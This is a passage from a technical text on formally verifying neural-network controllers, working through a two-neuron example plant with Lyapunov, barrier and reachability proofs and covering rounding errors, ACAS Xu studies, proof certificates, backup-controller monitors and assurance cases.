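The formulas contain squares and products, which most network verifiers do not accept. Teuber and colleagues replace them with piecewise-linear bounds, use an existing verifier to find regions that may contain violations, and then check each region exactly. A ReLU network is linear within each region, so the exact check involves only the few input variables.

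The first cruise-control network had four layers of 64 neurons, and about 3% of its inputs led to unsafe actions. Retraining it twice, with about 13% of the training runs starting in the unsafe regions, produced a network that was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

The check took 124 seconds for gaps up to 100 and values of v between −200 and 200. Only one of four reachability tools proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds on 0.009% of these states. The 124 seconds do not include the time needed to design and prove the envelope. The proof also does not cover runs that leave the stated ranges, such as one in which the car falls more than 100 behind and then catches up.

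Teuber and colleagues also checked networks with 270 neurons that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft in level flight, with a separate network for each previous advisory. They proved two of the eight networks safe and found thousands of unsafe regions in each of the other six. In one case, the network reversed earlier advice to climb, which led to a near-collision six seconds later. The check excluded "clear of conflict" advisories. For aircraft that were not in level flight, a partial search found violations even in the two networks that had passed.

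A follow-up study shows that this method can also expose faults in the requirements. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a model of single-lane highway driving remains collision-free for unlimited time. When they applied the result to a neural network, they found inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator supplied with it. After trying to fix these, they still found many counterexamples, which they took as a sign of problems in the training environment.

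### A small controller and its requirements

The following controller is small enough to check by hand. The plant grows by 20% at every step, and its actuator cannot push harder than 1:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t),  |u(t)| ≤ 1

The network has two ReLU neurons:

u = 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1) + ReLU(0.7x − 1)

Both neurons switch at a distance of 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 from zero, which gives three cases:

| State | Command | Next state |
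|---|---|---|
| x below −1.43 | 1 | 1.2x + 1 |
| x between −1.43 and 1.43 | −0.7x | 0.5x |
| x above 1.43 | −1 | 1.2x − 1 |

Suppose an engineer requires the state to settle within 0.1 of zero in five steps from any start within 4 of zero:

|x(0)| ≤ 4 → F≤5 G (|x| ≤ 0.1)

### No controller can meet the five-step deadline

This requirement is consistent, since a run that starts at zero and stays there satisfies it. To find out whether it is realizable, suppose that the state starts at 4 and the controller always pushes as hard as it can. Whatever the controller does, u is at least −1, so

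5 − x(t+1) = 5 − 1.2x(t) − u(t) ≤ 1.2(5 − x(t))

The distance below 5 is 1 at the start and can grow by at most 20% per step. Therefore x(t) ≥ 5 − 1.2ᵗ:

| Step | 1.2ᵗ | Lowest possible state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.488 | 2.512 |
| 8 | 4.300 | 0.700 |
| 9 | 5.160 | −0.160 |

After five steps the state is still at 2.5 or above, so the deadline is unrealizable, and training a better network would not help. Nine steps are enough, because a push of 1.2 × 0.700 = 0.84 brings the state from 0.700 to zero at step 9, and a command of zero keeps it there. States closer to zero are no harder to bring back.

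The same calculation limits the starting set. At x = 5, a full push gives 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5, so the state cannot get closer to zero, and from any state beyond 5 it moves further away. A requirement covering all starting states within 6 of zero would therefore be unrealizable with any deadline. Suppose the engineer keeps the starting set and changes the deadline to ten steps.

### The output stays within its limit

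The network must never command a push larger than 1. For x between −4 and 4, the outputs of the two neurons lie between 0 and 3.8 and between 0 and 1.8. From these ranges, interval arithmetic gives a u between 1 − 3.8 = −2.8 and 1 + 1.8 = 2.8, which is too wide a range to prove the limit.

Linear bounds prove it once the verifier cuts the box at zero. For x between 0 and 4, the first neuron's output is exactly 0.7x + 1, so u = −0.7x + ReLU(0.7x − 1). The remaining ReLU is at least 0.7x − 1 and at most 0.45x. This gives

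−1 ≤ u ≤ −0.25x ≤ 0

For negative x the signs are reversed, so |u| never exceeds 1.

### The equilibrium is stable

Take V = x². Within 1.43 of zero, each step halves the state, so V falls by 75%. Between 1.43 and 4, the next state divided by the current one is

(1.2x − 1)/x = 1.2 − 1/x

This ratio increases with x and reaches 1.2 − 0.25 = 0.95 at x = 4. Each step multiplies V by at most 0.95² = 0.9025, so V falls by at least 9.75%. The same result holds for negative states.

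The state therefore gets closer to zero at every step and never leaves the set |x| ≤ 4. By the Lyapunov theorem, zero is asymptotically stable and every state that starts in this set converges to it.

### The network misses a ten-step deadline

From x = 4, the network produces these states:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 4 | 3.8 | 3.56 | 3.272 | 2.926 | 2.512 |

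| Step | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 2.014 | 1.417 | 0.708 | 0.354 | 0.177 | 0.089 |

The state is still 0.177 after ten steps, so the network fails the ten-step deadline despite being stable. It applies its maximum control input for seven steps, as the fastest controller would, but then only halves the state at each step.

To prove that the network settles in 11 steps from every permitted start, reachability analysis begins with the whole interval from −4 to 4. For these states, ReLU(0.7x + 1) is at least 0.7x + 1, and ReLU(0.7x − 1) is at most 0.225x + 0.9. The next state is therefore at most

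1.2x + 1 − (0.7x + 1) + 0.225x + 0.9 = 0.725x + 0.9

This is 3.8 at x = 4, which is exact. By symmetry, the lower end is −3.8. Repeating the calculation with new lines at each step gives exactly the values in the table, and after 11 steps the interval runs from −0.089 to 0.089. Each later step halves the interval again, so the state stays within 0.1 of zero forever. With interval arithmetic, the first step would have given −7.6 to 7.6, and the sets would have kept growing.

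The decay rate from the stability proof gives a much later time. It guarantees that |x(t)| ≤ 4 × 0.95ᵗ, which falls to 0.1 when

t ≥ ln(40)/(−ln 0.95) = 3.689/0.0513 = 71.9

so the guarantee is 72 steps. The rate of 0.95 applies exactly only at x = 4, and everywhere else the state shrinks faster. Using 0.95 only down to 1.43, which takes 21 steps, and 0.5 after that, which takes four more, reduces the guarantee to 25 steps. That is still more than twice the true figure.

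The engineer can repair the network by changing both weights of 0.7 to 0.9. The repaired network pushes at full strength for one more step. The state reaches 0.700 at step 8 and then shrinks to 0.3 times its previous value at each step, giving 0.210 at step 9 and 0.063 at step 10. The calculations below use the original network.

### The plant grows faster than the model

Every result so far is for a plant whose state grows by 20% per step without control. Suppose the true gain is 1.3 instead of 1.2. From x = 4, the network still pushes at full strength, but the next state is 1.3 × 4 − 1 = 4.2. The next three states are 4.46, 4.80 and 5.24, and the state keeps growing without bound. No controller could prevent this, because a full push cannot stop the growth from any state above 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33.

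The stability proof still holds for smaller errors. For a gain of a, the state moves inwards from 4 only if 4a − 1 < 4, so a must be less than 1.25, which allows an error of about 4%. The deadline is more sensitive to error. With a gain of 1.22, the network is still stable, but it needs 13 steps to settle from 4.

### A disturbance that leaves the system safe but unsettled

Now return the gain to 1.2 and add an unknown disturbance d at each step, such as a gust of wind:

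x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + d(t),  |d(t)| ≤ 0.2

Suppose that the state must also never go beyond 4. Take the barrier function h = 4 − |x|. For |x| between 1.43 and 4, the next state is at most 1.2|x| − 1 + 0.2 in size, so

h(x(t+1)) ≥ 4 − (1.2|x(t)| − 0.8) = 1.2h(x(t)) ≥ 0

Closer to zero, the next state is at most 0.5 × 1.43 + 0.2 ≈ 0.91 in size, so h is again positive. The set |x| ≤ 4 therefore remains forward invariant.

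By Li and colleagues' general condition, the set V ≤ ρ is forward invariant if V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)) + ν for every permitted disturbance and ν/κ ≤ ρ. With V = |x|, κ = 0.05 and ν = 0.2, ν/κ is exactly 4, so the set |x| ≤ 4 would not stay invariant under any larger disturbance.

The settling requirement now fails. If the state starts at 4 and the disturbance is always 0.2, the next state is

1.2 × 4 − 1 + 0.2 = 4

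so the state never moves. From 3.9, the same disturbance lets the state fall to 0.4, where 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4, and it remains outside the required band.

To stay within 0.1 of zero, a state at the edge of that band must not leave it. With disturbances of up to D, this requires 0.5 × 0.1 + D ≤ 0.1, so D can be at most 0.05. If D is exactly 0.05, a state that starts above the band may never enter it, because a constant disturbance of 0.05 only halves the state's distance from 0.1 at each step. D must therefore be below 0.05 to guarantee that the state enters the band and stays there. Even then the deadline changes, because with disturbances of up to 0.03 the network can take 13 steps to bring the state into the band.

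### Which technique caught which fault

| Fault | Caught by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|
| No controller can settle in five steps, or return from 5 or beyond | Realizability check | Consistency check |
| The network needs 11 steps when ten are allowed | The run from 4 and reachability analysis | Realizability check and Lyapunov proof |
| With a true gain of 1.3, the state diverges from 4 | Repeating the calculation with a different gain | Every proof that assumes a gain of 1.2 |
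| With a disturbance of 0.2, the state can stay at 4 | Checking the settling requirement with the disturbance included | Barrier function |

The Lyapunov function and the direct check of the output revealed no faults. The Lyapunov function proved that every state within 4 of zero returns to zero when the gain is 1.2 and there is no disturbance, and the direct check proved that the network's output never exceeds what the actuator can deliver.

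## From the proved model to the running system

The stability proof for the small controller assumed that the plant's state grows by exactly 20% per step, that the network reads the state exactly and without delay, and that the processor computes with real numbers. No running system meets all these assumptions. An engineer can extend the proof to cover the differences between the model and the running system, or monitor the system and switch to another controller if something goes wrong. Either way, someone has to measure the size of these differences.

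### Errors in the plant model

A plant model can have the wrong parameters, as when a true gain of 1.3 made the state diverge. It can leave out part of the physics, such as the flexing of a wing, or describe a new motor when the real one is worn. The usual way to cover such errors is to collect them in a disturbance w. The closed loop becomes x(t+1) = f(x(t), w(t)), where f now includes the controller, and the proof has to hold for every w within some limit.

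The previous section applied a simple form of a condition from Li and colleagues, which a verifier can check. Let ψ(w) measure the size of the disturbance, and suppose that it never exceeds v. For every x in the box with V(x) ≤ ρ, and every permitted w, the next state must be in the box and satisfy

V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),  where v/κ ≤ ρ

If V(x) is at most ρ, the next value of V is at most (1 − κ)ρ + v. Since v is at most κρ, this is no more than ρ, so the state stays in the set. A disturbance may push V up, but at the edge of the set the controller removes at least as much as the disturbance adds. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

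V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x(0)) + v/κ

The state therefore approaches the smaller set V ≤ v/κ, but it may never reach the equilibrium.

For the small controller, with V = |x|, κ = 0.05 and ρ = 4, the limit v from the previous section is 0.2. An error of δ in the plant's gain changes the next state by δx, and the size of this change is at most 4|δ|. The condition therefore allows a gain of up to 1.25, the same limit as in the direct calculation.

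Motor wear uses up part of the same allowance. If a worn motor can push with a force of only 0.9, the missing 0.1 counts as a disturbance and leaves 0.1 for the wind. If the wind still reaches 0.2, the state can go from 4 to 1.2 × 4 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 4.1, which is outside the set. The proof then depends on a maintenance requirement to replace the motor before its maximum force falls below a stated value.

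Treating a parameter error as a disturbance also ignores the fact that its effect shrinks as the state nears zero. With a gain of 1.24, the extra term is 0.16 at x = 4 but almost nothing near zero. The condition with v = 0.16 guarantees only that |x| eventually approaches 3.2 or less, whereas the real state converges to zero. It is better to give the verifier the gain as an extra input, with a range from 1.2 to 1.24, and prove the ordinary Lyapunov condition for the whole range. As with the changing weights of an adapting network, this is practical for only a few parameters.

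A learned plant model needs its own error bound. Dai and colleagues, for example, proved stability for a network that approximated the plant. If the engineer has the plant's equations, a verifier can compute a sound bound on the difference between them and the network, which the engineer can include in v. A network learned from measurements has no equations to be compared with, so the engineer has to derive the bound from data.

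### Where the disturbance limit comes from

The theorem takes v as given. An engineer can estimate it by recording the real plant's behavior, subtracting the model's prediction from each measured next state, and taking the largest difference plus a margin.

Supporting such a limit takes a lot of data. If 1% of all steps exceeded it, the chance of recording 299 independent steps that all stayed within it would be about 5%. A recording like that therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that at most 1% of steps exceed the limit. But a controller that acts 20 times a second takes 72,000 steps an hour, so a 1% rate would still mean 720 steps over the limit every hour. Showing with the same confidence that at most one step per hour exceeds it would take about 216,000 independent steps within the limit, or three hours of recording.

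Even that calculation is optimistic, because successive steps are not independent. A gust lasts for many steps, and three hours recorded in calm air are poor evidence about a storm. The recording also covers only the states the plant visited, and test pilots have good reason to avoid the edge of the certified set, where the limit matters most.

Exceeding the limit does not always break the guarantee. From x = 1, the small controller brings the state to 0.5, so only a disturbance above 3.5 could push it out of the set, whereas from x = 4 a disturbance above 0.2 could. Statistical evidence for v is therefore more persuasive when the system spends nearly all its time well inside the set, though the result is then a probability rather than a proof for every run.

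### Sensor errors and cameras

If a sensor reads x + e instead of x, the network computes its command for x + e. The small network's output changes by at most 0.7 times the change in its input, so the sensor error acts as a disturbance of at most 0.7|e|. Keeping this disturbance within the previous section's limit for settling, just under 0.05, therefore requires a sensor accurate to about 0.07.

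When the sensors measure only part of the state, the learned observer of Yang and colleagues updates its estimate x̂ by the rule

x̂(t+1) = f(x̂, u) + φ(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − φ(x̂, 0)

where f is the plant model without disturbances, φ is a network, y is the sensor reading and h(x̂) is the reading that the model predicts. The last term guarantees that a correct estimate stays correct. The proof assumes that the only uncertainty is in the initial conditions, so it covers a wrong first estimate but not a noisy sensor. Noise makes y differ from h(x̂) even when the estimate is right, which pushes the estimate away from the truth. To cover it, the engineer would have to add a disturbance to the Lyapunov condition, and the certified region would probably shrink.

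Nobody can write down h exactly for a camera, as the TaxiNet requirements showed. The engineer can instead treat the camera and its image-processing network as one sensor with bounded error. The proof then covers the rest of the loop, and the error bound becomes a requirement on the image processing. Only tests on images can support that requirement. The errors may be far from random, since a shadow along the runway could shift the estimate the same way in every frame, and a constant error can keep the plant away from its target indefinitely.

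### Delay and the time between control steps

Suppose that each command from the small controller reaches the plant one step late:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t−1)

The previous section repaired the network by raising its two weights from 0.7 to 0.9, so that it settled within 0.1 of zero in ten steps. Starting from 4, with no command in the first step, the two versions now compare as follows:

| Weights | Steps to settle without delay | Steps to settle with delay |
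|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 11 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 61 |

The repaired network performs better than the original in the model but much worse with the delay. With the delay, both networks overshoot zero and oscillate. Near zero, the size of the oscillation is multiplied by √0.7 ≈ 0.84 at each step with the original weights and by √0.9 ≈ 0.95 with the new ones, so it dies out more slowly after the repair. At a weight of 1 the delayed oscillation would not shrink, although without the delay any weight up to 2.2 gives a stable loop. The F-15's adapting network oscillated for a similar reason.

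The delay also invalidates the certified set. The state rises from 4 to 4.8 before the first command arrives. If it starts above 4.17, it passes 5 in that step, and no later command can bring it back.

A disturbance limit is a poor way to account for a delay, because the error depends on earlier commands and can be as large as 2 when the command switches from one extreme to the other. For a fixed delay, the engineer can make the previous command a state variable, which describes the loop exactly but adds one dimension to the state.

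Real control periods also vary, for example when another task occupies the processor. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, by Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, addresses this timing uncertainty together with imperfect perception. A proof can allow for varying periods by leaving the length of each one open. In an example from *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020), a vehicle drives along a line towards a goal. The controller picks an acceleration, and an opponent picks how long it lasts, from T/2 to T. The vehicle must come within a small tolerance of the goal and never pass it. The upper limit on the period is needed for safety and the lower limit for progress, because without a lower limit the opponent could choose ever shorter periods and fit infinitely many into one second.

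### Rounding errors

The proofs in the earlier sections assume exact real arithmetic, but processors round. Near zero, the small network computes its command as 1 − ReLU(0.7x + 1). In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number above 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ larger. If x is 10⁻⁸, the sum 0.7x + 1 rounds to exactly 1 and the command is exactly zero. The state then grows by 20% per step until it is large enough to change the rounded sum. Strictly speaking, the equilibrium is unstable in the running program, although the proof over real numbers is correct. This instability makes no practical difference here, because the state stays within about 10⁻⁷ of zero.

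Rounding errors can become significant when a network uses large numbers internally. Suppose that one layer adds 10,000,000 to the command and the next layer subtracts it. With real numbers, the two operations cancel, so the stability proof still applies. But 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are all whole numbers, so every command rounds to −1, 0 or 1. The controller does nothing until the state is more than about 0.71 from zero, then pushes at full strength. Unless the state lands exactly on zero, it never settles within 0.1 of zero.

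Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, applied the same technique to image classifiers. He used a certifier that other researchers had formally verified. It computes without rounding and certifies that no image within a given distance of a test image will get a different label. He searched for violations on three ordinarily trained models at the standard distances and found none. He then added a bias of 1,000,000 to each neuron in the last hidden layer of one model and cancelled it in the next layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found a nearby image that the 32-bit network labelled differently. Similar changes to the other two models gave 204 and 370 false certificates. The search could miss cases, so these counts are minimums.

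Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved a verifier's results for an existing network, and built networks for which another verifier returned wrong results.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that more precise arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this problem, because the verifier would still analyse a different function from the one that runs. The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A parallel processor may change the order between runs. The researchers built networks that change their behaviour when they detect a particular precision or order of arithmetic, and these networks caused every verifier they tested to give wrong results.

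An engineer has several ways to deal with rounding:

- Bound it separately. Murray keeps the sensitivity bound for the real-number network and adds a proved limit on how far rounding can move the outputs. His certifier rejects every certificate that he had disproved. For a controller, the engineer could include such a limit in v.
- Use fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces numbers evenly. Nexus, a tool that Thevendhriya, Ghosh and Lohar (2024) describe in *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combines reachability analysis with a fixed-point version of the controller whose error has a sound bound.
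- Include rounding in a proof for unlimited time. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, extend proofs in differential dynamic logic to controllers with finite precision.
- Verify the program itself. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code whose correct results they knew. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% and an incorrect one for 3%, so they left most cases undecided.

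In a controller with ordinary weights, rounding error is likely to have much less effect than wind or sensor error. It still needs a proved limit, because a stability proof over real numbers would be the same if the weights included a hidden 10,000,000.

### A compressed collision-avoidance system

Engineers sometimes replace a large controller with a smaller one that imitates it. For example, the 45 ACAS Xu networks compress the original design, a large lookup table, by a factor of about 1,000. Much of the research on them has checked single decisions, such as whether the aircraft turns when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

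Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the aircraft avoid each other. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from a near collision, which they define as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation:

1. Divide all near collisions into small sets of states. The first attempt used about 1.27 million.
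2. Calculate which states could have led to each set one second earlier, for each possible turn command.
3. Round those states to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and keep the ones for which it gives the command in question.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the two aircraft are beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet. In the latter case there is a path from a permitted start to a near collision.

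The method found such paths within a minute. They belonged to the version with rounded states, so Bak and Tran replayed them with the original networks and found near collisions there too. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In another, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect the jump caused this failure.

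Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters averaged about 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one near collision in every 14 batches.

Bak and Tran took 32 minutes to prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded states. Their proof also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other at 1,200 feet per second each close 2,400 feet in that time, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. They note that the method could be extended to cover the time between checks.

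The study did not analyse the original table, which might fail in the same encounters, so it does not show that compression caused the failures.

If engineers round the state in the aircraft as well, the proof covers the controller used in flight. The network then has finitely many possible inputs, and the analysis runs the network on the relevant ones instead of bounding its output. The analysis therefore includes the network's rounding errors, provided that the aircraft's computer produces the same outputs as the computer used for the proof.

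Another approach is to prove that the compressed controller agrees with the original. A Safety Net, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) applies to collision avoidance, combines a network with a lookup table. For each box of inputs, a verifier checks whether the network's possible advisories are consistent with the table's. The system can then rely on the network only where they are consistent. This removes compression errors but preserves any mistakes in the table.

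Compression can also help verification, if there is a proved limit on the difference between the original and compressed networks. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) checked one property of 27 ACAS Xu networks using compressed versions with two hidden layers of ten neurons. If a small network satisfies the property by more than the limit, the large one satisfies it too. This was much faster, but nine of the 27 results were inconclusive, because a violation in the small network may not exist in the large one.

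### Proof certificates

A verifier is a large program and may contain errors. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes directly verifying a mature verifier as close to infeasible. The verifier can instead output a certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check.

Take the claim that the small network never commands less than −1 for x between 0 and 4. In this range u = −0.7x + ReLU(0.7x − 1). The verifier assumes that u < −1 and splits on the remaining neuron:

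- If the neuron is active, then u = −0.7x + 0.7x − 1 = −1, which contradicts u < −1.
- If the neuron is inactive, then 0.7x ≤ 1 and u = −0.7x. But u < −1 requires 0.7x > 1, which is again a contradiction.

The certificate lists the split into cases and, for each case, the inequalities to add and the multiplier for each. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right.

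Marabou, the solver that found the faults in Boeing's collision-avoidance network, can produce such certificates. Its own checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, so its arithmetic is open to doubt. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote another checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the mathematics the checker relies on, including Farkas' lemma (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024).

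Certificates can be extremely large because a proof that a property holds may need a separate argument for every combination of cases, whereas a single input can show that it fails. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), a way to always produce short proofs would settle a major open problem in computer science, and may not exist. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues removed unnecessary steps from certificates. Their best method made the certificates 37% to 82% smaller and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

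Most of the stability proofs described earlier came from alpha-beta-CROWN or dReal, so Marabou's certificates do not cover them. A certificate for a branch-and-bound proof could list the boxes with a linear bound for each, and a checker could recompute the bounds with safe rounding. That list could be very long, since the verifier examined 154 million boxes for the 2D quadrotor. The checker also could not detect that someone gave the verifier the wrong formula. The proof for the vertical take-off aircraft would have passed the check even though its code left out almost half of the intended box.

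### Switching to a backup controller

If engineers cannot prove enough about a network, they can let it control the plant only while a simpler, proved controller could still take over. A monitor checks the state at every step and switches to the simpler controller when necessary.

Suppose that an unproved network controls the small plant with disturbances of up to 0.2, and that the backup always pushes towards zero at full strength when the state is far out. The previous section's calculation shows that this backup keeps the state within 4 once it is there. If the monitor allowed the network to act up to |x| = 4, the network could push the wrong way and send the state to 1.2 × 4 + 1 + 0.2 = 6, beyond recovery. The monitor has to switch at a threshold h from which one bad command still leaves the state within 4:

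1.2h + 1 + 0.2 ≤ 4, so h can be at most 2.33

If the switch takes effect one step late, the network can give two bad commands and the threshold drops to 0.94. The F-15's monitor had a similar problem during the simulated pitch fault.

The engineer therefore has to prove that the backup keeps the plant safe from every state in some set, and that the plant is still in that set when the backup takes over. The proof must allow for the worst command the network can give, the switching delay and any error in the monitor's readings. If a sensor can be wrong by 0.1, for example, the threshold of 2.33 becomes 2.23. The code for the monitor and the backup also has to be correct, but the engineer only has to prove one thing about the network, which is that it cannot bypass the switch.

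A monitor that checks commands as well as states intervenes less often. At x = 3, the next state stays within 4 for any command up to 0.2, so a network that pushes the state towards zero can keep control. *CESAR* (2023) describes how to derive such rules automatically. In its train example, braking is always safe, while acceleration is allowed only if the end of the track is far enough away. Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second, can accelerate at 0.5 and brake at 1 metre per second squared, and chooses once a second. If it brakes now, it needs 200 metres to stop. If it first accelerates for a second, it covers 20.25 metres in that second and then needs 210.1 metres to stop, so the rule permits acceleration only with more than about 230.4 metres left.

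Cautious assumptions cause unnecessary interventions. If the disturbance never exceeded 0.02, the backup could keep the state within 4.9, and the threshold for the small plant would rise from 2.33 to 3.23. An engineer who assumes 0.2 as a precaution gives up the range between those two thresholds.

A faulty reading can also trigger the switch. At 40 checks per second, one false alarm per million checks means a false alarm about every seven hours. On a train, a false alarm may cause a delay. On a damaged aircraft, it would disconnect the adapting network when the pilot most needs it, so the backup must also be acceptable when the aircraft is damaged.

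Switching back from the backup controller needs its own rule, because two controllers that are each stable can make the state grow if the system alternates between them, as the example with position and speed showed. If both keep the state in the same set, alternating is safe, but the state may never settle. One remedy is to keep the backup in control until V has fallen well below its value at the previous switch.

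A monitor can also compare each measured state with the model's prediction and raise an alarm if the difference exceeds v. This detects a worn motor or an unexpected gust. But the proof for the backup usually relies on the same plant model and the same v, so after an alarm that proof may not hold either. In the earlier example with a gain of 1.3, the monitor could report the fault, but no backup with the same motor could bring the state back from 4.

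## Assurance cases and certification

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. It collects the proofs, tests and measurements that different teams produce, so that a certifier can look for the step nobody has supported. Engineers build one from four kinds of statement:

- A claim is either true or false, such as "the state never goes beyond 4".
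- An argument explains why several smaller claims together imply a larger one.
- Evidence, such as a proof, a test report or a measurement, supports the smallest claims directly.
- An assumption is something the argument relies on without supporting it.

### A case for the small controller

Take the two-neuron controller from the earlier sections, whose plant grows by 20% per step and whose actuator cannot push harder than 1. A barrier function proved that the state stays within 4 if the disturbance never exceeds 0.2. For a real machine, the top claim would be "in the stated operating conditions, the plant's state never goes beyond 4". The four links from the first section support it:

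| Supporting claim | Evidence from formal techniques | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of 4 is the right requirement | Realizability and consistency checks | Hazard analysis of what happens beyond 4, and expert review |
| The modelled closed loop stays within 4 | Barrier function, for disturbances up to 0.2 | Independent check of the proof |
| The model covers the real plant | None | Measurements of the plant, motor and wind |
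| The running software matches the modelled controller | Bound on rounding errors | Timing tests, and a check that the loaded weights are the verified ones |

The figure of 0.2 connects the proof to the measurements. Everything that the model leaves out has to fit within it, so the engineer has to divide it up. Suppose the plant's gain may be wrong by 0.02, which changes the next state by up to 0.08 at the edge of the set. If the worn motor may fall short by 0.04 and the wind may add 0.07, the total is 0.19, which leaves 0.01 for rounding and anything else. In the worst case, the state goes from 4 to

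1.22 × 4 − 0.96 + 0.07 = 3.99

Each share then becomes a claim that needs support. Tests support the gain figure, a maintenance schedule supports the motor figure, and an operating limit forbids use in stronger wind. The proof shows only that these shares are small enough.

### An assumption that nobody supported

The proof also assumes that the state starts within 4 of zero. Suppose another controller normally runs the plant and hands over to the network when something goes wrong. The starting set in the proof came from the requirements, but the team that wrote the handover logic never saw it. In an emergency, the network takes over when the state is 4.5. Under the worst permitted conditions, the next state is 1.22 × 4.5 − 0.89 = 4.60, and the state keeps growing.

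Every proof in the case is still correct, but the top claim is false. A proof that the state stays within 4 if it starts within 4 does not support the claim that it stays within 4 unless there is also evidence that it starts there. A tighter bound or a machine-checked certificate would not help. The engineer has to restrict when the handover can happen or show that it always happens in time.

### Why confidence does not multiply

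If the four supporting claims each have a 95% chance of being true and are independent, all four hold with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Dependence between the claims could lower this figure only slightly, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 4 × 5% = 20%. The probability that all four hold therefore lies between 80% and 95%.

Multiplying two proofs' chances of failure is a serious mistake when the proofs share an assumption. Suppose the network's safety proof and the backup controller's proof each have a 5% chance of not applying to the real plant, and 4 of those 5 percentage points come from the possibility that the plant model they both use is wrong. The chance that both proofs fail is then at least 4%, which is at least 16 times the 0.25% that multiplying gives.

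The same applies to evidence that appears to confirm a proof. A million simulated runs can find an error in the proof, but they provide no evidence about the real plant's gain if the simulator uses the same equations as the proof. A bench test with one real motor would provide some evidence about that gain.

### The inspection rover

Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues, in *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance*, combined formal requirements, proofs and an assurance case for a rover. It explores an indoor grid of known size, drives to points of interest, avoids obstacles and recharges when necessary. They used NASA's AdvoCATE, a tool for building assurance cases, together with FRET and several verification tools. Farrell and colleagues later summarised the work, which had four main steps:

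1. Carry out a hazard analysis of the rover's architecture in AdvoCATE and derive requirements from it.
2. Write the 28 requirements in FRET.
3. Model the system in Simulink, in Lustre (a language for control software) and in Event-B, which lets a designer add detail in stages and prove each stage consistent with the one before.
4. Check the requirements on these models with Kind 2 and with Rodin, the proof tool for Event-B.

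The rover has a vision component that detects obstacles and an infrared component that finds unusually hot grid squares. One software agent picks the hottest square as the next goal, a planner computes routes that avoid obstacles, and another agent picks the shortest route. Farrell and colleagues do not describe any of these components as a neural network.

The proofs covered models of the rover, for requirements such as "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0". None of the 28 requirements can fully specify asymptotic stability, because FRET's logic cannot fully express it. A proof about the battery needs an assumption about how much charge each move uses. A proof that a route avoids every obstacle on the map does not cover obstacles that the vision component missed. If a neural network detected the obstacles, the assurance case would need a separate claim about its errors, supported mostly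 by tests on images.

The study also shows that connecting the tools takes manual work. FRET automatically translates requirements into contracts that Kind 2 can check, but people have to translate them into Event-B by hand. Seven requirements involved phrases like "for every", which FRET cannot express, so the researchers used placeholder variables and filled in the full meaning later. Each manual step needs its own check, since a mistake would result in a valid proof of the wrong claim.

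*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) addresses this mismatch by deriving the formal property from the assurance claim, for robots modelled in a language called RoboChart. Assurance cases often cite an existing verification result instead, which leaves the reader to confirm that the result matches the claim. Deriving the property from the claim would help with a case like the vertical take-off aircraft, where the code checked about half of the intended region. However, someone still has to confirm that the derived property and the tool's settings are right.

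### Where certification stands in late 2026

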